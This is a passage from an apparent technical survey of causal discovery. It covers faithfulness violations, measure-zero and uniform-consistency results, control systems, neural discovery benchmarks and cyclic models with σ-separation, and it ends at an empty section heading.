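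The same thing can happen with continuous variables. Marx and colleagues describe a case in which two independent Gaussian causes determine only the sign of their effect, which is positive when both causes have the same sign. Tests on pairs of variables usually found no dependence, while a test on all three reliably found it. They also mention a currency dataset with strong three-way interactions, so this pattern occurs in real data too.

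A single chain can violate faithfulness too. Weinberger (2017), in *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences*, discusses a philosophers' example in which a dog bites off a terrorist's right thumb, so the terrorist sets off a bomb with the left hand instead. The bite affects which hand presses the trigger, and pressing the trigger causes the explosion, but the bite makes no difference to whether the bomb explodes. Faithfulness also fails when some variables are exact functions of others, as in the grill without wind.

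### The measure-zero argument

All these violations depend on exact numerical values. If the effect of food on weight loss were −1.1 instead of −1.2, exercise would have a total effect of 0.05. If switch 2 were up 60% of the time, the record would read "on" 42% of the time with switch 1 up and 58% with it down. The terrorist example works only if the terrorist is exactly as reliable with the left hand as with the right.

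The main defence of faithfulness is that such coincidences have probability zero. Let a, b and c be the coefficients of X → Z, Z → Y and X → Y. The two routes cancel only if c = −ab. The possible values of the three coefficients fill a three-dimensional space, and those that satisfy this equation form a surface, which has zero volume (Lebesgue measure zero).

The general argument for a fixed graph has four steps.

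1. Take any independence that the graph does not imply. It holds only for parameter values that make a certain polynomial equal to zero. In the example, the polynomial is c + ab.
2. This polynomial is not zero everywhere, because if S does not d-separate two variables, at least some parameter values make them dependent given S.
3. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero.
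4. A finite graph has only finitely many such independences, and finitely many sets of measure zero still have measure zero when combined.

Parameters drawn at random from a smooth distribution therefore produce an unfaithful model with probability zero. Spirtes and colleagues proved this for linear models with Gaussian noise, and Meek extended it in 1995 to variables with finitely many values. Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2026), in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, note that Meek's 1995 proof relied on a property that does not hold in general, and that Meek published a corrected version in 1998.

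Researchers widely believed that the result also held for other distributions, but Boeken and colleagues knew of no proof. They prove it for a broad class of parametric models called conditional exponential families. The unfaithful parameter values again have measure zero, provided that certain regularity conditions hold and at least one parameter value is faithful.

"Measure zero" has no standard meaning when we allow all distributions, because the space of all distributions has no natural notion of volume. Boeken and colleagues instead prove that among all distributions that satisfy the Markov condition for a given graph, the faithful ones form an open and dense set. "Open" means that a small enough change to a faithful distribution leaves it faithful. "Dense" means that there are faithful distributions as close as we like to any unfaithful one. They measure closeness by the largest difference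 between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

Given a suitable independence test, PC and FCI therefore converge on the right answer for an open and dense set of models within the classes these results cover. The results also apply to graphs with hidden variables, if we require faithfulness only among the measured variables.

This is weaker reassurance than measure zero, because an open and dense set can still have small measure. For example, list all the fractions between 0 and 1 and put an open interval around each, with lengths 0.005, 0.0025, 0.00125 and so on. The intervals form an open and dense set, but they cover at most 1% of the range from 0 to 1. So the theorem for unrestricted distributions shows that unfaithful distributions never fill a whole region, but it doesn't show that a randomly chosen distribution is probably faithful.

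### When something tunes the parameters

Measure zero implies probability zero only if nothing coordinates the parameters. Weinberger cites the philosopher Daniel Steel's precise condition that each parameter must vary continuously, even when we hold any of the others fixed. If c always equals −ab, fixing a and b also fixes c, so the condition fails.

Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, compares unfaithful systems to rational numbers, which have measure zero among the real numbers. We still use rational numbers constantly, because we don't choose numbers at random. Scientists don't choose systems to study at random either. Biologists, for example, often study organisms that survived because their internal processes balance.

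Andersen's main example is sea slugs in estuaries, where the saltiness of the water changes with the tides. The slugs can seal themselves off from the water, and their muscle cells have two ion pumps that together keep the balance of sodium and potassium steady. Ancestors with badly matched pumps would have died, so natural selection favours parameter values that cancel the effect of the water outside. The cancellation holds over a range of salt levels, so the resulting independence is much less fragile than one that arises by accident.

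The example supports the general point better than it supports exact independence. In the mollusc study that Andersen quotes, the concentrations of both ions fall in less salty water and rise in saltier water. The balance between the ions may stay constant, but the amount of salt in the cells depends on how salty the water is. Andersen answers this sort of objection by arguing that a researcher who does not yet know the graph cannot tell an exact cancellation from an approximate one.

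Engineers sometimes produce exact independence on purpose. A one-time pad encrypts a message by combining each bit with a random key bit by exclusive-or. The message is a cause of the encrypted text but is independent of it, so an eavesdropper learns nothing about the message from it. Training a neural network also adjusts its parameters together towards a goal, so we cannot assume that they are unrelated.

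Cartwright and the economist Kevin Hoover argue that policymakers do the same. In Steel's version of the example, a city improves its roads, which makes people drive faster and would otherwise cause more deaths. The city therefore hires more police, but because of its budget, it hires only enough to cancel the increase. If the plan works, better roads and traffic deaths are independent, as the city intended.

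In *Whether Non-Correlation Implies Non-Causation*, Neufeld and Kristtorn (2005) defend faithfulness against Cartwright. They accept that it has exceptions but hold that it is true with probability one, and they use causal graphs to diagnose cases where it fails. Their appeal to probability one does not really answer Cartwright, who disputes its assumption that nobody has tuned the parameters.

Weinberger replies more directly by asking what it means for a parameter to have a probability. The parameters of any one causal model are constants. They can vary only if something outside the model varies, and we should then add that to the model as a variable. In the road example, the missing variable is the city's decision whether to offset the extra deaths. Suppose half of all cities do and half do not. Roads and deaths are independent in the first group and dependent in the second. Conditional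 independence given the decision would require independence in both groups, so the larger model does not violate faithfulness.

Natural selection fits the same scheme. The missing variable is survival, which is a common effect of the parameters instead of a common cause, and a biologist conditions on it by collecting only living slugs.

This diagnosis is good, but it helps a researcher only if the data contain some cases without cancellation. If every city in the dataset hired enough police, the decision never varies, and adding it to the graph changes nothing. The slug example has the same problem, because nobody can measure the slugs that died out.

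When two routes cancel by coincidence, Weinberger argues that a model without the coincidence is preferable on explanatory and predictive grounds, but not that the coincidence is improbable. In the exercise example, the graph X → Z ← Y implies that exercise and weight loss are independent whatever the coefficients are, while the true graph implies this only if its coefficients happen to match. Weinberger's rule may be sensible for choosing a working hypothesis, but here it would favour the false model.

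### Control systems

A thermostat can make a cause and its effect uncorrelated without any precise matching of parameters. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) argues that this is true of control systems in general, which actively hold some quantity near a target despite outside disturbances. Other examples are cruise control and the regulation of body temperature.

Let P be a room's temperature relative to the target, D the effect of the weather on it, and O the effect of the heating. In Kennaway's simplest example, with a fixed target,

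P = O + D

rate of change of O = −kP

where k is a positive number that sets how strongly the controller reacts. The heating increases for as long as the room is too cold and decreases for as long as it is too warm. The arrows are D → P, O → P and P → O. The weather affects the heating only through the room temperature, since the thermostat has no other information about the weather.

We can derive the correlations in three steps.

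1. P is proportional to the rate of change of O. The average of O times its own rate of change, over a period of length T, is half the change in O² divided by T. O stays within limits, so this average shrinks to zero as T grows. The same reasoning shows that P averages zero. O and P are therefore uncorrelated.
2. Since D = P − O, and P and O are uncorrelated, the covariance of P and D is just the variance of P. Their correlation is the standard deviation of P divided by that of D. The better the controller works, the smaller this ratio is.
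3. The covariance of O and D is minus the variance of O. If r is the correlation of P and D, the correlation of O and D is −√(1 − r²), which is close to −1 when r is small.

Kennaway simulated this system for 1,000 seconds with k = 100 and a disturbance that varied on a scale of about one second. The disturbance varied 23.2 times as much as the controlled variable, so the formulas predict correlations of 0, 0.043 and −0.999. The simulation matches them closely:

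| Pair | Arrow between them? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Heating and room temperature (O, P) | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Weather and room temperature (D, P) | Yes | 0.043 |
| Heating and weather (O, D) | No | −0.999 |

The only strong correlation is between the weather and the heating, which have no arrow between them. The room temperature, which carries the weather's influence to the heating, has almost no correlation with either. Unrelated disturbances of this kind often have a chance correlation of a few hundredths over 1,000 seconds, so someone with only the data would treat both small correlations as zero. PC would join the heating to the weather and leave the room temperature unconnected.

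The measure-zero argument does not rule out the zero correlation between the heating and the room temperature, because that correlation stays zero for every positive value of k. If the weather is Gaussian, so are the heating and the room temperature, and their zero correlation then means that they are independent at any one moment. The correlation between the weather and the room temperature is small but not zero.

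Imperfect measurement makes the dependence harder to detect. With complete data, heating plus weather equals room temperature exactly, so the correlation between the sum and the temperature is 1. When Kennaway assumed that the investigator could measure only 90% of the variance in the disturbance (here, the weather), that correlation fell to 0.13. The unmeasured 10% was still large compared with the variation that the controller left in the temperature.

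Faithfulness can fail in a control system even when the graph has no loop, so we can't blame the failure on a violation of acyclicity. Weinberger removes the loop by giving each variable a separate copy for each moment in time. The example is the Watt governor, a device with spinning weights that swing outwards as a steam engine speeds up and reduce its supply of steam. A brief change in the engine's workload affects its speed at the next moment, and a chain of arrows leads from there to its speed a hundred steps later. By then the governor has corrected the speed, so the earlier workload and the later speed are uncorrelated.

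Weinberger concludes that such failures are widespread and that the measure-zero argument does not apply to them, because no paths cancel. In many such systems, though, the dependence fades without reaching zero. If a loop halves every deviation at each step, the effect after a hundred steps is about 10⁻³⁰ of its original size. That model would still count as faithful under the theorem, but no dataset would be large enough to detect the dependence.

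Weinberger and Kennaway disagree about how much harm this does. Weinberger argues that it does none if the researcher chooses the right time scale. An oven in a room with a thermostat raises the room's temperature for a few minutes but does not affect it in the long run, so a long-run model correctly has no arrow from the oven to the temperature. Kennaway regards control systems as a fundamental obstacle in the life and social sciences, where researchers often don't know which quantities an organism is controlling.

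A shorter time scale does not always restore the correlations. When Kennaway made the disturbance ten times faster than the controller's response, the heating and the room temperature in the simple example still had zero correlation, because one remains proportional to the other's rate of change. It can help to record the system often enough to see how each variable changes from one moment to the next. Weinberger's position therefore seems right for someone who already knows roughly how fast the system corrects itself, but a researcher looking for unknown controllers may not know this.

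Experiments on control systems can also mislead. Kennaway points out that a candle placed next to a thermostat cools the rest of the room, because the thermostat turns the heating down. An investigator who had not found the thermostat might look for a way the furnace detects candles.

### Averaging over a system's states

A cause can also have opposite effects at different times. *When Dependence Disappears* (2026) argues that this is common in nonlinear dynamical systems, whose parts interact differently depending on the state of the whole, and that it can produce near-independence without finely tuned parameters. If S is the hidden state, the data show only an average over the states that the system passes through:

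P(Y | X) = average over s of P(Y | X, S = s).

If X raises Y in some states and lowers it in others, the two effects can largely cancel in the average.

The paper illustrates this with predators and prey, whose relationship it says changes sign between a phase of collapse and a phase of recovery. The phases it describes don't show a change of sign. Predators suppress prey growth during collapse, and a decline in predators allows prey to recover during recovery, so more predators mean less prey growth in both phases.

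Watering a plant is a clearer example, because it helps when the soil is dry and harms when the soil is waterlogged. Suppose a gardener waters either a little or a lot, without checking the soil, and the soil is dry half the time. If the benefit and harm are equally large, this example has the same structure as the staircase light, with the soil as the second switch. Watering and growth are exactly independent unless we also record the state of the soil.

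With continuous quantities, we can write growth as Y = SX + noise, where S is +1 in dry soil and −1 in waterlogged soil. X and the noise each have variance 1 and are independent of S and of each other. If the soil is dry half the time, X and Y are uncorrelated. If it is dry 60% of the time, their correlation is 0.14. Exact cancellation therefore still requires a special value, here an equal split of time between the two states. The argument is more convincing about weak dependence, because it needs only a rough balance between the states, which the system's own dynamics might produce.

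X and Y are uncorrelated in this model, but they are still dependent. The variance of Y is 1 when X is 0 and 5 when X is 2, because unusual amounts of water can raise or lower growth by a lot. A test that detects only linear relationships would miss this dependence, but a more general test could find it.

A strongly mixing system gradually loses all statistical trace of its earlier states. The paper's appendix proves that in such a system, the value of X now and the value of Y after a delay become independent as the delay grows. The theorem covers only long delays, but the main argument concerns the effect of X on Y at the next step.

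*When Dependence Disappears* suggests convergent cross mapping as an alternative to independence tests. This method uses the past values of one variable to reconstruct the state of the whole system, then checks whether the reconstruction predicts the other variable. The paper acknowledges that critics have found the method unreliable when variables move in step, when they share a periodic driver, and when the data are short or noisy.

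The paper also concedes that exact independence is rare in these systems. Its argument relies on the claim that a sufficiently weak dependence looks the same as independence in a finite sample.

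## Nearly unfaithful distributions and finite samples

The measure-zero argument is about independences that hold exactly. With finite data, a test cannot distinguish a correlation of exactly zero from one that is very close to zero. PC deletes the edge in both cases, so it can make mistakes even on a faithful distribution if one of the dependences is too weak to detect in the sample.

Suppose a researcher estimates a correlation from n independent samples. If the true correlation is near zero, the standard error of the estimate, meaning its typical distance from the truth, is about 1/√n. The usual 5% test reports a dependence when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true correlation ρ therefore sits exactly at the threshold when

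n = (1.96 / ρ)².

For a correlation of 0.02, this gives 98², or about 9,600 samples. Even then, random error pushes the estimate below the threshold about half the time. Detecting the correlation 80% of the time takes about 19,600 samples.

In the exercise example, changing the effect of food from −1.2 to −1.1 makes the distribution faithful, with a correlation of 0.034 between exercise and weight loss. But in a study of 1,000 people, the test misses this correlation about four times in five, and PC then returns the same wrong graph as before.

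### Why no sample size is safe

A procedure is pointwise consistent if its probability of error shrinks to zero as the sample grows, whatever the true distribution is. PC has this property under its usual assumptions, but the sample size it needs depends on the true distribution, which the researcher doesn't know. Uniform consistency is stronger because it requires that, for any error rate we choose, one sample size is large enough for every distribution the assumptions allow.

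Robins, Scheines and colleagues proved in *Uniform consistency in causal inference* (2003) that when there may be hidden common causes, the Markov condition and faithfulness are not enough for uniform consistency, except in useless procedures such as one that always answers "no conclusion".

One of their examples has smoking X, disease Y and a hidden common cause Z, each with variance 1. Let a be the effect of Z on X, b the effect of X on Y, and c the effect of Z on Y. The correlation between smoking and disease is then b + ac. With b = 0.72, a = 0.9 and c = −0.8, the correlation is zero, which violates faithfulness. If c is −0.79, faithfulness holds and the correlation is 0.009, which takes about 47,000 samples to reach significance at the 5% level. If c is −0.799, it takes about 4.7 million. Smoking has the same large effect on disease in all three cases, but for any sample size, some value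 of c makes the correlation too small to detect.

The problem also arises without hidden common causes if the time order is unknown. Robins and colleagues consider four variables with the same graph as the grill. For any sample size, some faithful model in which the meat affects the flame produces almost the same data. The proof covers every kind of test, including Bayesian and score-based ones.

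This is a worst-case result. The set of misleading distributions shrinks as the sample grows, so a Bayesian who gives every graph a fixed prior probability and uses a smooth prior over the coefficients can still converge on the truth. How much the result matters in practice depends on how common the misleading distributions are.

### Strong faithfulness

Zhang and Spirtes proposed a way to exclude them in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2003). Their condition uses partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains between two variables after removing the linear effects of a set S. For a number λ between 0 and 1, a Gaussian distribution is λ-strong-faithful to a graph if

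|partial correlation of X and Y given S| > λ

whenever S does not d-separate X and Y. If S does d-separate them, the Markov condition makes the partial correlation zero. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary faithfulness.

Every dependence is now either absent or larger than λ, so one sample size can be enough to tell which. Zhang and Spirtes proved that PC-style testing is then uniformly consistent for linear Gaussian models without hidden common causes, however small λ is.

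The condition also rules out weak arrows, which seems too strict because many real causes have small effects. Zhang and Spirtes considered a milder assumption, that a small partial correlation implies a small direct effect. This allows weak arrows, but the algorithm must return "no conclusion" more often. In *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (2015), Spirtes and Zhang looked for weaker conditions of this kind.

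### How common near-violations are

In *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) measured how much of the space of linear Gaussian models violates strong faithfulness. They drew each coefficient uniformly between −1 and 1 and gave every noise term a variance of 1.

With three variables and an arrow between each pair, the unfaithful models lie on six surfaces inside a cube of possible coefficients. These surfaces have no volume, but strong faithfulness also excludes every model close to them, so each surface thickens into a region with volume. Larger and denser graphs have more surfaces, and the surfaces curve more, so the excluded regions fill more of the space.

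The simplest case is a tree, in which every variable except the first has exactly one parent. If any arrow's coefficient is smaller than λ in size, strong faithfulness fails. Each coefficient avoids this with probability 1 − λ, and a tree with p variables has p − 1 arrows, so the share of models that violate the condition is at least

1 − (1 − λ)^(p − 1).

This is only a lower bound because it ignores weak dependences between variables far apart in the tree. Uhler and colleagues derived similar bounds for a single ring of edges whose arrows do not form a causal loop, and for a graph in which one variable affects another through many parallel intermediaries. They also simulated 10,000 random graphs at each density. The table gives the share of violating models for ten variables. Its random graphs average two neighbours per variable, and the second column gives the value of n from the formula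 for a correlation of size λ.

| λ | Samples needed | Tree, at least | Ring, at least | Eight parallel routes, at least | Random graphs, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 384 | 61% | 99% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01 | 38,000 | 9% | 37% | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 0.001 | 3.8 million | 0.9% | 4.5% | 64% | about 70% |

So even with millions of samples, most of these small random graphs contain at least one dependence that a test would probably miss.

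PC does not test every conditioning set, so a violation may not affect it. But Uhler and colleagues found violations only slightly less often when they counted just the partial correlations between neighbours, with conditioning sets of limited size. Weak arrows explain only some of the violations. When they kept every coefficient at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 away from zero, violations became much rarer in trees but stayed about as common in dense graphs and graphs with many parallel routes, where strong effects can nearly cancel.

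These percentages depend on drawing the coefficients uniformly. Uhler and colleagues note that coefficients concentrated near zero would produce more violations, and coefficients near ±1 fewer. One missed dependence may affect only a few edges, so a violation need not make the whole output wrong. *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (2026) also reports that near-violations can be very common in simulations, although violations of a weaker condition it proposes were rare.

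### Neural discovery methods

Neural causal discovery is a form of score-based discovery that uses neural networks to predict each variable from its possible parents. Most such methods are differentiable, meaning they gradually adjust the strength of all possible arrows, with a penalty for loops, instead of testing independences one by one. In *Since Faithfulness Fails*, Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) asked whether near-violations of faithfulness limit these methods too.

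They generated data from random graphs, using small random neural networks with added Gaussian noise as the causal mechanisms. To estimate λ for each dataset, they computed partial correlations of the variables' ranks, which also capture curved relationships that consistently rise or fall, and chose the threshold that best distinguished d-separated pairs from the rest. Even among sparse six-variable graphs, only about half the distributions were strong-faithful at λ = 0.03, and about 20% at λ = 0.1.

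This estimate of λ is rough. Estimates below 0.01 typically varied by about 70% of their own size across new samples from the same models. Rank correlations can also miss a dependence like the staircase light's, which a neural network could learn.

Their first experiment avoided a graph search by scoring every acyclic graph. For 90 five-variable models, they trained a separate network for each variable and each possible set of parents, then used these networks to compute the scores. The method found the right equivalence class for 6 models with 80 samples, 26 with 250, 34 with 2,500 and 35 with 8,000. Models solved with 20 samples had an estimated λ of around 0.2, while those that needed 8,000 were all below 0.05.

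They then compared four existing methods, DCDI, SDCD, DiBS and BayesDAG, on 30 graphs of each size. The table gives their F1 scores, which combine the share of reported edges that are correct with the share of true edges found. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | 5 variables | 10 variables | 30 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCDI | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| SDCD | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| DiBS | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
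| BayesDAG | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

An F1 score of 0.85 is incompatible with Olko and colleagues' statement that every method got more than half of the edges wrong. Scores fell for all four methods between five and ten variables, then diverged as the number of variables grew further.

Larger samples didn't reliably improve results in tests on ten-variable graphs with sample sizes from 20 to 8,000. DCDI stopped improving at about 250 and DiBS at about 800, while BayesDAG improved only slightly. SDCD began to improve after 250 but never matched DCDI.

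Across 90 ten-variable distributions with 8,000 samples each, errors tended to be fewer when the estimated λ was higher (rank correlation −0.46). Density may explain part of this moderate correlation, since denser graphs tend to have both a lower λ and more edges to get wrong.

Olko and colleagues conclude that the field needs a new paradigm. This goes further than their evidence, which comes from small random networks. They acknowledge that real distributions might be more favourable, but think this improbable. Better estimates of how well each graph fits may also help. *Amortized Causal Discovery with Prior-Fitted Networks* (2025) keeps the same kind of score but estimates the fit with a different type of network, and reports better accuracy than standard methods on a synthetic benchmark.

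### Methods that tolerate exact cancellation

Yi, He and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025). They ran 12 algorithms on datasets that each contained 2,000 samples and violated one of eight assumptions. To violate faithfulness, they made the two effects cancel exactly wherever a variable X affected Z both directly and through Y.

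The table gives the average number of edges each method would need to add, remove or reverse in linear models with ten variables. For the last column, the researchers rescaled every variable to variance 1 but added no cancellations.

| Method | Baseline | Cancelled routes | Rescaled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph | 25.6 | 26.1 | 26.7 |
| PC | 12.4 | 13.9 | 12.4 |
| Greedy equivalence search | 13.8 | 17.8 | 13.8 |
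| NOTEARS | 1.5 | 2.7 | 18.0 |
| GOLEM | 1.4 | 2.1 | 17.5 |
| NoCurl | 2.0 | 2.2 | 27.2 |
| DAGMA | 1.2 | 2.1 | 17.9 |

Cancellation barely affects the last four methods, which are differentiable. They can succeed because they use information besides independences. Yi and colleagues cite a theorem that if all the noise terms in a linear model have equal variance, the true graph gives the best least-squares fit in large samples. Their baseline data meet this condition, but cancellation makes some noise variances twice as large as others. This removes the guarantee and may explain the small increase in errors.

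Rescaling the variables removes the information about their variance, and the differentiable methods then do worse than PC. Their tolerance of unfaithfulness in this test therefore depends on measuring the variables in units that happen to reveal the causal order. The comparison is also generous because the researchers chose the best settings for each method on each dataset.

In nonlinear models, most methods made fewer errors after cancellation. For example, DAGMA's average fell from 13.5 errors to 8.6. Yi and colleagues suggest that cancellation makes sparse graphs easier to infer.

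Nonlinear data were difficult in both studies, even without deliberate violations. Neural methods averaged 12 to 14 errors on ten-variable graphs in Yi and colleagues' baseline, and 17 to 21 in Olko and colleagues' somewhat different tests. The two groups disagree about the prospects of differentiable methods, but they measured different things. Yi and colleagues added exact cancellations to models that may already have contained many near-violations, so the small change in errors does not show that near-violations are harmless.

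### Data with thousands of correlated variables

A researcher can collect activations from a language model on as many texts as they like, so 9,600 samples are easy to get. But activations at neighbouring positions in a document are not independent, so 9,600 of them carry less information than 9,600 independent samples would.

The required sample size grows with the number of tests. Among 4,000 variables there are about 8 million pairs to test, even before conditioning on any other variables. If all the pairs were independent, tests at the 5% level would still report about 400,000 dependences. Keeping the chance of any false report below 5% means raising the threshold from 1.96 to about 5.8 standard errors, and a correlation of 0.02 then needs about 84,000 samples to reach it.

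Strong correlations between variables make direct effects harder to detect. Suppose X and W each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, and Y = 0.2X + noise of variance 1. X and Y have a correlation of 0.196, which is significant at the 5% level with 100 samples. Holding W fixed removes 98% of the variation in X, and the correlation drops to 0.028, which takes about 4,800 samples to reach significance. With fewer samples, PC will often delete the true edge between X and Y.

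The bounds of Uhler and colleagues also become severe at this scale. For a tree of 4,000 variables, at least half the models violate strong faithfulness unless λ is below about 0.00017, which corresponds to roughly 130 million independent samples. With 28 parallel routes between two variables, the number of samples rises to about 10²⁰. Transformers have many parallel routes because each component's output is available to every later layer. These figures are for linear models with random coefficients, so they are not estimates for a trained network, but they make it unsafe to assume that a large dataset will solve the problem.

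When PC deletes an edge in such data, the deletion shows only that any dependence was too small for one of its tests to detect. Intervening gives better evidence. Robins and colleagues point out that uniformly consistent tests exist for randomised experiments, and researchers can run these experiments on activations by setting them to random values.

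## What acyclicity says and where feedback breaks it

Almost every causal system discussed so far, apart from control systems, has been acyclic. Acyclicity guarantees a causal order and exactly one solution of the equations for each combination of external inputs. When those inputs are independent, it also guarantees that d-separation implies conditional independence.

An intervention only removes arrows, so an acyclic model keeps these properties under any intervention. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) shows that models with loops can lose all of them. For example, the equations X = Y and Y = X hold whenever the two variables are equal, so they don't determine a distribution. If we change the first equation to X = Y + 1, no values satisfy both.

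### A loop between two variables

Suppose X is the number of foxes in a region and Y the number of rabbits, each measured as a deviation from its average. Rabbits feed foxes and foxes eat rabbits, so each causes the other:

X = aY + e₁

Y = bX + e₂

The outside inputs e₁ and e₂ are independent. Substituting each equation into the other gives

X = (e₁ + ae₂) / (1 − ab)

Y = (be₁ + e₂) / (1 − ab).

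This solution exists only if ab ≠ 1. If ab = 1, the equations can hold only when e₁ + ae₂ = 0, which has probability zero for continuous inputs.

If both inputs have variance 1, the covariance of X and Y is (a + b) / (1 − ab)², which is zero when a = 0.5 and b = −0.5. Foxes and rabbits are then uncorrelated, and independent if the inputs are Gaussian, so PC would delete the edge between them. Yet adding foxes would reduce the rabbits, and adding rabbits would increase the foxes. This violates faithfulness as the exercise example does, through an exact match between the coefficients and the noise.

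A loop can also make an effect look larger than it is. Suppose bees (X) and clover (Y) help each other, with a = b = 0.5. Their correlation is 0.8, and if the inputs are Gaussian, the acyclic model Y = 0.8X + noise fits the data perfectly. That model implies that adding one unit of bees adds 0.8 units of clover, but the true effect is 0.5.

Feedback complicates the search for hidden common causes. If we know that Y does not affect X, then a difference between the distribution of Y when we observe X and when we set X reveals a hidden common cause. When X and Y are in the same loop, this difference can appear without one. Bongers and colleagues knew of no simple criterion for detecting a hidden common cause of two variables in the same loop.

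### Whether the system reaches its equilibrium

The solution of the equations describes an equilibrium that a real system may never reach. Suppose bees and clover each respond to the other's numbers in the previous season, while the outside inputs stay fixed. Every two seasons, each population's deviation from the equilibrium is multiplied by ab, so the system settles only if ab lies between −1 and 1. With a = 2 and b = 1, the equations still have a unique solution, X = −e₁ − 2e₂, which implies that a permanent boost to the bees leaves fewer bees. In fact, both populations would move further and further from this equilibrium.

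For larger systems, let B be the matrix of coefficients and I the identity matrix. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) gives the invertibility of I − B as the condition for a unique equilibrium and lists convergence as a separate condition. The system converges if every eigenvalue of B is less than 1 in absolute value. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026) includes this stronger condition in its definition of a model, so it considers only equilibria the system can reach.

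An intervention can destroy a stable equilibrium. *Discovering Cyclic Causal Models by Independent Components Analysis* (2012) describes a loop whose coefficients multiply to 2, which would be unstable alone, but a second loop with a product of −1.5 counteracts it. Together they act like a loop with a product of 0.5, so the system is stable. Suppose the first loop includes bees and the second runs through a predator that eats them. If we hold the number of predators fixed, we cut the second loop, and the values in the first grow without limit. Observations of the stable system would not directly show that this could happen.

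### Unrolling the loop in time

One way to handle feedback is to unroll it in time, with a separate copy of each variable for each moment, as Weinberger did for the Watt governor. This season's rabbits affect next season's foxes, which affect the following season's rabbits, and no arrow points backwards in time. *Directed Cyclic Graphical Representations of Feedback Models* (Spirtes, 2013) treats a graph with loops as shorthand for an infinite acyclic graph of this kind.

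Unrolling can reveal effects that a single snapshot hides. Suppose

Xₜ = 0.5Yₜ₋₁ + noise

Yₜ = −0.5Xₜ₋₁ + noise

with fresh noise of variance 1 each season. Foxes and rabbits in the same season are still uncorrelated. But the number of foxes has a correlation of −0.5 with the next season's rabbits, and the number of rabbits has a correlation of 0.5 with the next season's foxes. A researcher with seasonal records can recover both arrows.

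Averaging brings the loop back. If we average the first equation over T seasons, we get

average X = 0.5 × (average Y) + average noise + 0.5(Y₀ − Y_T) / T.

The last term appears because the foxes respond to the number of rabbits over a period that starts and ends one season earlier. It becomes negligible as T grows, and the same happens in the equation for rabbits. The long-run averages therefore satisfy the equations of the original two-variable loop, including its zero correlation, even though the process that produced them has no loop. To avoid this, a researcher needs records at least as frequent as the system's responses.

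### Equilibrium models and σ-separation

When such records don't exist, we can instead model the equilibrium directly and keep the loop in the graph. We then need to know which independences the graph implies. Spirtes proved that d-separation remains valid for linear equations with independent inputs, but it can fail for nonlinear ones.

Consider two neighbours who each adjust their music in response to the other's. Let W and Z be the two volumes, measured as deviations from normal, and let X and Y be how strongly each neighbour reacts:

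W = XZ + e₁

Z = YW + e₂

These are the equations of Spirtes's counterexample, in which X, Y and the two inputs are independent and Gaussian. The graph is X → W ⇄ Z ← Y, where W and Z form a loop.

The volumes W and Z together d-separate X from Y. Every path from X to Y has one of the volumes in the middle of a chain, and conditioning on that volume blocks the path. But X and Y are dependent given the volumes. The solution for the first volume is

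W = (Xe₂ + e₁) / (1 − XY),

and the solution for Z has the same denominator. When XY is close to 1, both volumes are therefore enormous. If we observe moderate volumes, XY is probably not close to 1, so learning that X is 2 makes it unlikely that Y is near 0.5.

In the joint density, the dependence comes from the factor |1 − XY|, which cannot be written as a function of X times a function of Y. (Spirtes prints the inverse of this factor, which cannot be written that way either.) The same factor appears if X and Y always lie between −0.9 and 0.9, so the failure does not depend on equilibria that the neighbours would never reach. In a linear loop, the corresponding factor is the constant |1 − ab|, which creates no dependence.

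The local form of the Markov condition fails even for linear loops. In the same graph, the parents of W are X and Z, and Y is not an effect of W, so the local form implies that W and Y are independent given X and Z. But Z is a common effect of W and Y, so conditioning on Z makes W and Y dependent.

*Markov Properties for Graphical Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Forré and Mooij, 2017) introduced σ-separation as a replacement for d-separation. It changes one rule for blocking paths, which *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) states in terms of the original graph. Conditioning on the middle variable of a chain or fork always blocks the path under d-separation, but under σ-separation it does so only if that variable has an arrow along the path to a variable outside its own loop. The rule for colliders stays the same.

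On the path X → W → Z ← Y, W's only outgoing arrow leads to Z, which is in the same loop, so conditioning on W no longer blocks the path. Conditioning on Z opens the collider. X and Y are therefore not σ-separated given the volumes, and the rule no longer implies the false independence. In an acyclic graph no two variables share a loop, so the two rules agree.

To justify this, we replace the equations of each loop with their solution. W and Z then become functions of X, Y and the two inputs, so we can represent them with an acyclic graph and apply ordinary d-separation. This requires each loop to have exactly one solution for any values that enter it from outside.

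Yes/no variables can cause a different problem. In 1996 Pearl and Dechter claimed that d-separation is valid for discrete variables whenever the whole set of equations has a unique solution. Neal (2011), in *On Deducing Conditional Independence from d-Separation in Causal Graphs with Feedback*, gave a counterexample, which works as follows in a slightly simplified form:

1. A and B are independent coin tosses. C and D copy each other, so on their own they could both be 0 or both be 1.
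2. F copies E. If C correctly records whether A and B differ, E is 0. Otherwise E is the opposite of F.
3. E cannot be both equal to F and its opposite, so the only solution is the one where C correctly records whether A and B differ.

No arrows lead from A or B to C, and C d-separates A from B. Yet given C, the value of A determines the value of B. Setting A can also change C, which we would not expect from the graph.

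Neal reports that Judea Pearl suggested repairing the claim by requiring some order of updating the variables that always leads to the solution, whatever their starting values. In the example, E and F can keep flipping forever. Bongers and colleagues instead require a unique solution for every set of variables that includes all the causes of its members. The pair C and D fails this test because it has two solutions.

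Bongers and colleagues also define a class of "simple" models, in which every subset of the equations has a unique solution. Many algorithms designed for acyclic graphs work for this class with little or no change. These algorithms still need a version of faithfulness. In 2021, Bongers and colleagues knew of no proof that violations of the σ-separation version have measure zero.

### How software enforces acyclicity

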